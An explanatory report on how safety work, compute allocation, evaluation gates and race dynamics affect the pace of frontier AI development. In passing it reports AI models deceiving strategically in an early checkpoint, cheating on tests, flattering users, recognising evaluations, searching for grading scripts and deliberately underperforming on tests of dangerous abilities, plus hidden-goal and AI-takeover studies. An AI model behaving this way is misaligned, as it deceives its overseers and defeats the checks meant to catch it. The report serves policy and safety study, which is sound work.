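Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks, to January. This delay is separate from its paused releases and its limits on internal use, although Johnson's headline merges the delay with the paused releases. The delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly describes it as a delay to training.

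How a delay affects research depends on which step is delayed. Researchers can still use the new model if only its release is paused, but they have to work with the old one if internal use is limited. If pretraining is delayed, they keep their existing models but get the next one later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that Anthropic's pretraining delay doesn't apply to the rest of its research and development.

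This helps explain why the AI Futures Project expects a six-week delay to set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they discover. The new model could still come out the full six weeks late. A lab that repeatedly waited two weeks before using new models for research would lose more progress than one that postponed a single training run by six weeks.

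Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference (running finished models). Rojas reports that their new projects include alignment work. Lifland's estimate covers only the late start of pretraining, and losing that many people could slow capabilities research by more than two or three days.

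## Does safety research run alongside development cost any time?

The engineers whom Anthropic moved from pretraining to alignment work aren't holding up any release, but their old projects now have fewer people. Most parallel safety research has a similar effect. No other task waits for it, so it doesn't hold up the schedule directly. But labs can't get all the chips and skilled staff they want, so some of what safety research uses would otherwise have gone to capabilities research, which makes models more capable. Published estimates imply that moving 5% of the chips used for capabilities research to safety sets a lab back one to three weeks for each year of research.

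### Who gives up the chips

Suppose a lab plans an interpretability study that needs 1,000 chips for six months. If it can rent the chips from a cloud company and hire people who wouldn't otherwise have worked on its models, the study costs only the rent and the salaries. Cancelling it would save money, but no model would come out sooner.

This assumes that the lab has no better use for another 1,000 chips, but frontier labs usually do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" shared between research, model development, customers and internal use. According to the filing, demand has historically exceeded the available capacity, and Anthropic buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments made long before it uses the chips. Lead times are also growing, and Epoch AI estimates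 that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to them. A lab can order extra chips for safety research planned for 2028, but a safety team that needs chips next month has to take them from another use.

A lab could take the chips for safety research from those that serve customers. Capabilities research would then continue at the same speed, but the lab would lose revenue and some customers would get worse service. Gan, an economist, compares this with taking the chips from capabilities research, which delays every later model. In Gan's main scenario, AI would have a 75% chance of escaping human control if development went ahead at full speed. Giving safety research more compute, mostly early on and all of it taken from customers, lowers this to 51% without delaying any model. These percentages follow from risk judgments that Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so they are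 illustrations of the trade-off, not predictions.

A lab loses little research time if it gives its safety team old chips that are too slow for the main training run, though the safety team's work then takes longer.

### A formula for the time lost

Economists often describe research as a combination of two inputs:

research speed = C^α × L^(1−α)

Here C is the compute used for capabilities research, L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much compute matters. Compute and labour depend on each other. As Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a lab needs chips to tell good ideas from bad ones, and it needs ideas to test before the chips are useful.

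If the lab moves a share s of C to safety and keeps all its capabilities researchers, their research slows to (1−s)^α of its old speed. A year's worth of research then takes longer:

extra days = 365 × (1 ÷ (1−s)^α − 1)

With α = 0.6, moving 5% of the compute reduces the speed to 97%, and a year's research takes about 11 days longer. Moving 20% reduces the speed to about 87% and adds about 52 days. The speed falls by a smaller percentage than the compute because the researchers are still there and can drop their least promising experiments first.

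The share s is measured against the compute that capabilities research would otherwise have had. If capabilities research gets half of a lab's chips and a safety team takes 5% of the lab's total from that half, capabilities research loses 10% of its compute. The lost time is then about 24 days a year instead of 11.

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and published figures differ widely. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which α is 0.45. Gan assumes 0.5. In an appendix, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses an estimate for OpenAI of 0.67 for labour's exponent, which leaves 0.33 for compute. The paper's main model instead treats compute as the only input, partly to simplify the mathematics.

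| Basis for α | α | Extra days per year if 5% of compute moves | Extra days per year if 20% moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for OpenAI used by Whitfill and colleagues | 0.33 | 6 | 28 |
| Greenblatt's model, used by Tadepalli | 0.45 | 9 | 39 |
| Gan's assumption | 0.5 | 9 | 43 |
| Illustration above | 0.6 | 11 | 52 |
| Compute as the only input | 1 | 19 | 91 |

The lower rows may become more realistic as AI does more of the research. AI agents count as labour, but they run on chips, so a lab that gives up chips may also lose some of its labour. The formula also covers only the search for better methods. If the safety team's chips come out of the final training run as well, the model will be weaker or finished later. In the appendix, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving the growth of a lab's compute would slow the growth of its models' abilities by about 45%, even with the low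 figure of 0.33 for research.

Tadepalli also attributes more of Anthropic's recent acceleration to compute than METR does. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to below half.

However, the formula may exaggerate the loss over several years, because it assumes that the lab falls further behind at the same rate every year. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so a lab that gives up half its research compute has as much as it would otherwise have had six months earlier, and it never falls further behind than that. Halving the share of compute used for research at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress delays the end of that period by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute didn't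 grow. By the same reasoning, giving up 5% would put a lab at most about two weeks behind, and giving up 20% at most about two months.

### Moving people

The formula works for staff too, with the exponent 1−α. If α is 0.6, moving 5% of capabilities researchers to safety adds about eight days to a year's research. If the lab moves 5% of both its researchers and its compute, the research slows by the full 5% and takes 19 days longer. In a 2024 paper that Gan cites, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A lab that moved a third of both its chips and its researchers to safety would take 18 months to do a year's capabilities research.

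People are harder to reassign than chips. A security engineer may be of little use in pretraining. Some safety researchers joined a lab because of its safety work and would leave if the lab cancelled it, so the lab might not be able to move them to capabilities research.

In May 2024, OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25 within the company. But both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and at least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months.

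### What labs give to safety

Labs publish little about how they divide their compute. In 2026 Anthropic released a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as one of three measures of how fast AI is developing. The other two are how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

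Gan reports, using Anthropic's figures, that safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. If the other 94% went to capabilities, the formula suggests that cancelling all the safety work would save Anthropic 8 to 14 days a year, for α from 0.33 to 0.6. That week may not be typical, and the 6% figure depends on what Anthropic counts as safety.

Staffing figures are even less informative. About 5% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles in 2025, but that figure excludes its alignment researchers and counts people any large software company would need.

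OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team and said the team would get "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to this. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew's later summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, the team's actual share was around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

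The promise was vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. It also applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total then doubled every six months, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only about 1% of the total two years later.

The refusals suggest that the chips had other uses. If OpenAI had given the team 20% in a single year, all of it taken from capabilities research, that research would have been delayed by 52 days, according to the formula with α = 0.6. At 1 to 2%, the delay is two to four days. By this rough calculation, breaking the promise saved OpenAI's capabilities research about seven weeks in a year. The Superalignment team still published some research, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

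### Capping capabilities research

Some researchers want to use this competition for chips to slow AI down deliberately. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs limit the share of compute they spend on capabilities research and use the rest for customers and safety. They illustrate the idea with an invented lab, so these percentages don't describe any real company:

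| Use of compute (invented example) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer traffic that the lab also uses for training. Anthropic's actual split may be quite different. Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending, an upper limit well above the 19% in the example.

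Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress in which AI improves AI, by a year. Under the formula, cutting the capabilities share from 64% to 15% would slow research to 42% of its old speed if α is 0.6, or 62% if α is 0.33. That would produce a one-year delay if the explosion would otherwise have come about 9 to 20 months after the cap began. This calculation is crude because the formula may not hold for such a large cut and ignores the effect on training runs. Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on more lasting rules.

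Once a lab has reached a cap on capabilities research, it can give its remaining chips to a safety team without taking any away from that research. It would give up only the revenue it could have earned by using those chips to serve customers.

A cap works only if outsiders can check it. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how in a longer version under the same title. The lab would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on what data, and classify each one. Every two weeks, it could publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as *not* capabilities research. An outside auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat, for example by running experiments on someone else's chips.

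Classifying work is harder than logging it. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, so a lab's safety share would look smaller under their definition than under the lab's own. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward counting too much as capabilities work. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but then a lab under a cap couldn't use its spare compute for safety.

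*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem through a publication requirement. In its example, labs must use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for anything else. A lab would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. It could still do capabilities research under that label, but its rivals would benefit too.

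Limiting research also slows the search for better methods, which would continue under a rule that only delays training runs. Lifland (2026) adds in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that someone could steal the unused methods that accumulate during such a delay. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) say that compute caps are about as good as waiting periods on the use of new models, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

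### Safety research that makes a lab faster

Some safety research makes up for the time it takes by making models more useful. A model that cheats on tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, is a less reliable research assistant, so a lab that learns to prevent cheating gets a better tool. The alignment work on InstructGPT also improved the product.

With α = 0.6, the formula implies that a safety team using 5% of the research compute causes no net delay if its discoveries make the rest of the lab's research about 3% faster. A team using 20% would have to make it about 14% faster. A 3% speedup seems achievable for safety work on training or on the reliability of AI agents. Research on the risks of models that don't exist yet is less likely to produce one, at least in time to help the current project.

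This gives labs a reason to favour safety research with a commercial use. They might do much of that research without any promise or rule, while research that doesn't benefit the product has to compete for chips with work that does. This also complicates any rule that requires a fixed amount of safety research. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by setting the shares before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities.

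A safety project that speeds up the lab has a drawback for people who want more time before AI becomes dangerous, because it leaves less time for other safety research. How much this matters depends on whether a lab can make up for lost time by adding people.

### Research that needs years in sequence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, distinguishes between two kinds of alignment research. More people can speed up the first kind, such as checking thousands of conversations for signs of deception. The second kind, which might include developing a theory of how a model comes to have goals, takes years of work done in sequence because each step depends on understanding the last. If one group needs two years to find the right question, a second group can't start answering it until then.

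Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safety method requires three studies of two years each, every one building on the study before. Testing the method then takes another 40 researcher-years, which any number of people can share:

total time = 6 years + 40 researcher-years ÷ number of testers

Ten testers would bring the total to ten years, 40 would bring it to seven years, and 400 to just over six. The lab can't finish in less than six years, however many people it hires. The three studies are the critical path of the safety programme, even though no current release depends on them.

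Safety research run alongside development may also have a deadline. Suppose a lab expects to build a model in five years that would be dangerous without a certain safety method, and the method will take at least six years to develop even if work starts now. The lab must then either delay the model or build it without the method. If it later insists on having the method, each month lost now will delay the model by another month. This year's schedule doesn't show that delay, so it seems the first study could be postponed indefinitely without delaying a model, and cancelling it would free some chips and researchers.

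The same example shows why a safety project that speeds up capabilities can do more harm than good. If it made the lab's research 10% faster, the dangerous model would arrive about five months sooner, and the lab would have no way to recover that time for the three studies. The project might also do a lot of the testing in advance, but the lab could have hired more testers to do that.

Gan's model makes a similar distinction. At the starting allocation, half of the safety learning comes from things like studying models already in use, so it needs no dedicated compute and depends mainly on time. The other half depends on the safety team's compute, with diminishing returns, so quadrupling that compute speeds up total safety learning by only 50%. Slowing capabilities research gives both kinds of learning more time, so at the allocation Gan examines, taking a chip from capabilities research reduces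 the danger 25% more than taking one from customers. Gan assumes the even split, and nobody knows how much alignment research has to happen in sequence.

AI could shorten the sequence. If AI researchers think much faster than people, a two-year study might take them two months. They would speed up capabilities research too, so the net effect depends on which speeds up more. METR's evidence from Anthropic mostly concerns well-specified tasks, where a researcher can quickly tell whether a change has worked. Much of capabilities research consists of such tasks. A new theory of how models come to have goals would be much harder to check, so AI may speed up that work later than capabilities research, leaving even less time for it.

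## Can a gate be moved off the critical path without weakening it?

A lab can avoid much of the delay its gates cause without cancelling any of them, mainly by doing more of the work before the model is finished. But the early results may describe a different model from the one the lab releases, or arrive after the decision they were meant to inform.

### Testing earlier checkpoints

In the invented schedule, the lab saved ten days by running ten of its 14 days of tests on a checkpoint and only rechecking the final model. The difficulty is that it has then tested one model and released another. Later post-training can add abilities or weaken refusals, and new tools can make the same weights more dangerous. If the recheck shows that the early results no longer hold, the lab has to repeat those tests:

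average days saved = days of testing moved earlier × (1 − chance of a repeat)

If there is a 30% chance that the tests must be repeated, the lab saves seven days on average instead of ten. At worst, it finishes when it would have anyway and pays for the tests twice. The danger is that the recheck is too small to detect a change.

Suppose a checkpoint misbehaved in 1% of runs and later training raises this to 3%. A recheck of 200 runs would produce about two failures if the rate had not changed and six if it had tripled. A lab that repeats the full tests whenever it sees four or more failures will miss the tripling about 15% of the time, and will repeat the tests about 14% of the time when the rate has not changed.

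Models do change late in training. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and found so much strategic deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a set of training data, and inferred from its other tests that later training had largely fixed the deception. Training can also make behaviour worse. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises Apollo's joint work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly put a grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses.

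An early checkpoint is sometimes better to test than the final one. Apollo Research points out that a model with a hidden aim escapes detection only if it acts covertly with some skill and its reasoning doesn't reveal the aim. An earlier version may not be able to do both. Some problems also start long before there is a final checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught.

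Labs need a rule for when old results no longer apply. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or after six months of further fine-tuning. The time limit was originally three months, but Anthropic lengthened it in 2024 to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round of tests three days late. AISI suggests testing again when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer adds something significant such as web search, or when outside advances could bring out new abilities. These rules mostly track capability, so a model could become less honest without triggering any of them.

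### Automating tests and transcript review

Automation can greatly reduce how much people have to read. If people spent five minutes on each of 10,000 test transcripts, they would need about 833 hours, or just over five working days for a team of 20. If an AI model read them all and passed 2% to people, they would need about 17 hours, or about a working day for two.

Labs have published few timings comparing automated and manual testing. When Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that generates behaviour tests, in December 2025, it reported that four new sets of tests covering 16 models took only a few days to design, refine and generate.

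Automated investigators are quick but still miss a lot. In one 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and gave four teams of researchers three days to find it. Three teams succeeded. When an AI agent later investigated the same model, single attempts found the goal 13% of the time, and combining many parallel attempts raised this to 42%. Running more copies helps only if they don't all miss the same thing.

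Automated tests also miss whatever nobody thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and began withdrawing it within days. The test scores had looked good, but none of the pre-release tests specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Running a poor evaluation faster doesn't improve it, and as Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

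Models that recognise when they are being tested are a harder problem. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that signs of this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in some experimental models. Some models searched for the grading script during the test. When researchers suppressed the awareness, covert misbehaviour increased, so the ordinary test results had made the models look safer than they were. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that some models deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

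METR's measurements become unreliable once a model can handle tasks that take a person more than 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in that range, according to The Decoder. A lab can automate running and marking the tasks, but someone still has to write longer ones.

Automation weakens a gate least when the lab uses the time saved to have people look for problems the automated tests can't find. If the lab releases the model sooner instead, fewer people look for the problems those tests miss.

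### Building safeguards before a threshold is reached

Anthropic built ahead when it prepared its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. This approach saves time whenever the next model turns out to need the protection, and wastes money when it doesn't. It is worthwhile if:

chance of needing it × days saved × value of a day > chance of not needing it × cost of building it

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million, the next model has a 60% chance of needing it, and building it late would delay the launch by 40 days at $1 million a day. Building it early then saves an average of $24 million in delay costs and wastes an average of $8 million. The $20 million is wasted only if the model turns out not to need the safeguard, because otherwise the lab would have to pay for it anyway.

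Early safeguards may also make a lab more honest, because a lab that already has them in place has less to lose by admitting that a model has reached a dangerous level. Under Anthropic's old policy, that admission could trigger expensive work or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to make it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list this among the company's own reasons for changing the policy.

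However, a lab can prepare only for dangers it expects, using methods that exist. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, says the strongest security level defined by the research organisation RAND isn't currently achievable (Williams and Freund). Early safeguards also go out of date, as Anthropic's classifiers did after 18 months. Before relying on an old safeguard, the lab still has to attack it with the new model, and that final check stays on the critical path.

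### Placing outside evaluators inside the lab

Outside testers spend part of a short testing window learning how the lab's systems work. Evaluators who already work inside the lab can learn the systems and prepare their tests while the model is still training. They can also check things that no test of a finished model would show, such as whether the lab's monitoring covers all internal use.

Anthropic announced the first of its arrangements, with the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September 2026. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's team has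 six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report give some idea of what reviewers gain from access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

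For the section on automated research, METR also saw extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In its related study of research speed, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence.

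OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations:

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | Announced length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six people |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the monitoring | Not given |
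| Transluce | How well internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The insides of models, to monitor and debug training | Not given |

Transluce's staff will work on site and report to the public as well as the company, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the programme falls well short of this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

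Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but doesn't think the terms meet Altman's pledge. An evaluator who has to ask permission before following up a lead also loses some of the time that working inside the lab was supposed to save.

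It is too early to say how many days these arrangements save, since OpenAI's pilots are only a few weeks old. One weakness is that Anthropic funds Accenture's work, though it acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A more basic problem, which Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, so even an evaluator with full access may have little to check them against.

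Embedded evaluators can give a gate better evidence, but they don't replace it. They assess and publish, while the company still decides whether to go ahead.

### Replacing a test per release with periodic reports

A periodic report takes much of the risk assessment off the release schedule. Anthropic moved in this direction with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company still tests new models, but it now schedules its main risk analysis by date rather than by model release.

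| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Don't train or deploy the model, with an exception if a rival reaches the same level without similar safeguards | No general commitment to pause |
| Protection for more capable models | Company commitments | ASL-3 protections stay; most stronger measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
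| Main risk assessment | Tied to new, notably more capable models | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Models released between reports | Assessed before deployment | A published update if Anthropic judges a public model "significantly more capable" |
| Riskier internal models | No regular public report | An update within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that one poses significant extra risk |
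| Threshold for AI research | Could do the work of an entry-level researcher | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |

Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no rival is close. The other is when there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic must then match them. Version 3.1 made it clearer that the company may also pause whenever it thinks it should.

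The main reason Anthropic gives is competition. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found lists of required controls for future models too rigid. It adds, in the policy's recommendations for the industry, that one analysis could cover a broad group of models, so a developer wouldn't need a new one for each release. That would save time with little downside when a release is only a small update.

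Williams and Freund think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies, and object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

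But Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open admission to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the reports' coverage of internal models.

The change in timing is a separate problem, because the latest report may be out of date when a model is released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July. If reports came out every six months with a one-month lag, the information in the latest one would be four months old at an average release and seven months old at worst.

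Outside criticism comes even later. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its finding that the February report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. By then, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered, had been on sale for three months. METR's review of the August report came out 113 days after the period it covered. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before the required outside review begins, and the reviewer then has 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have that review finished before its board and trustees consider the report.

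Periodic assessments can still find problems that release tests would miss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed four-week period, whether or not a release was planned. Such assessments work well in addition to a gate, but replacing the gate with them leaves the lab to decide which releases need a new assessment.

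### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's COVID-19 vaccine programme launched in May 2020, was the best-known attempt to overlap safety testing with production. Vaccine developers normally run a small safety trial, then a medium-sized one, then a large one, and start mass production only once they expect approval. Moderna began its 600-person second trial in late May 2020 and its 30,000-person final trial on 27 July. It planned to follow the 600 volunteers for a year after their last dose, so waiting for that trial to finish would have delayed the final one by about a year.

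Factories made doses while the trials were still running. When the FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December, almost six million doses were ready to ship. Starting production after authorisation would have added months.

Pfizer's vaccine was the first to be authorised, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A new vaccine usually takes around ten years. Overlap explains only part of the difference. Researchers had already worked on the underlying technology for years, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials quickly recorded enough infections to give a result.

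The US government accepted that much of the money for Operation Warp Speed might be wasted. The programme's budget grew to about $18 billion. Its 2020 deals with AstraZeneca, Novavax, and Sanofi and GSK were together worth up to $4.9 billion, but the FDA had authorised none of their vaccines by the end of 2021. Pfizer paid for its own development, and the government's $1.95 billion order for its vaccine depended on authorisation.

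The FDA still had to wait for the evidence before making its decision. It wanted a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, and half the volunteers to have been followed for at least two months after their last dose. When a volunteer in AstraZeneca's trial fell ill in September, the US part of the trial stopped for more than six weeks, regardless of how many doses the factories had made.

Unlike an unapproved vaccine stored in a warehouse, an unreleased AI model can do damage, so a lab that overlaps training with safety work risks causing harm as well as losing money.

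### Telling overlap from corner-cutting

Operation Warp Speed overlapped manufacturing with trials without weakening the gate, because a bad trial result would still have kept the doses off the market. The same test for a lab is whether a bad result can still stop the next step. The result has to arrive before that step and apply to the model in question. Someone with the power to stop the step must also see the result and have agreed in advance what would count as bad.

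| Method | Overlap | Corner-cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | The final model gets a recheck, and a mismatch triggers a full repeat | The lab releases the final model on the old results |
| Automation | People investigate warnings before sign-off | The launch goes ahead while warnings wait for review |
| Building ahead | The lab tests the safeguard on the new model before launch | The lab assumes that the old safeguard still works |
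| Embedded evaluators | Their findings reach the decision-makers before sign-off | Their findings come out after the launch |
| Periodic reports | A new danger triggers a fresh assessment before release | The model goes out and the next report explains why |

Whether moving a gate weakens it depends on which step comes next. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview could have stopped widespread internal use, so it was a gate, even though it missed some bad behaviour. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards came too late to stop the limited release, but they could still have influenced the wider one. METR's criticism of the February risk report could improve later reports, but it couldn't stop the launch of Opus 4.6.

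A lab that has the power to stop a launch may still be unwilling to use it. If the lab announces a launch date, signs up customers and books computing power while the tests are running, a bad result costs it more with every day of overlap. The US government reduced this problem for vaccine companies by paying much of the cost of failure in advance, so a company with a bad trial result had less reason to argue with it. An AI lab usually bears that cost itself.

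## What do models of an AI race assume about safety and speed?

A lab has the most reason to skip a safety step when a rival is close. Researchers have built formal models of races between AI developers, and most treat safety as a single quantity that a lab can increase by giving up speed. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but the models can't show which safety work a lab in a hurry would drop first.

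### Racing to the Precipice

The standard model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score builds its AI first:

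score = c − s

The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The minus sign represents the assumption that safety slows a team down. A team that raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5 loses 0.1 points from its score, whatever kind of precaution it takes. The model gives the order in which teams finish, but no dates. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, states the assumption that higher safety standards are costly to implement and so slow a developer down.

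A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The drawback is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

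s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. Safety rises with μ, because skimping on precautions gains a team little when teams differ widely in capability.

The surprising result concerns information. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these disaster probabilities for μ = 2 and e = 1:

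| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable anyone is. When they know everyone's capability, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

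Later work casts doubt on the information result. In the 2013 model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* allows for less decisive races and finds that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, since rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. If a firm can hide its progress for longer, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. This result is more relevant to AI labs because they respond to each other over time.

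### The Chicago model

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, uses a budget instead of a score. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve the firm's chance of being first, while those put into safety lower the risk of "doom" but delay AGI because they can't also be used for speed.

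If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

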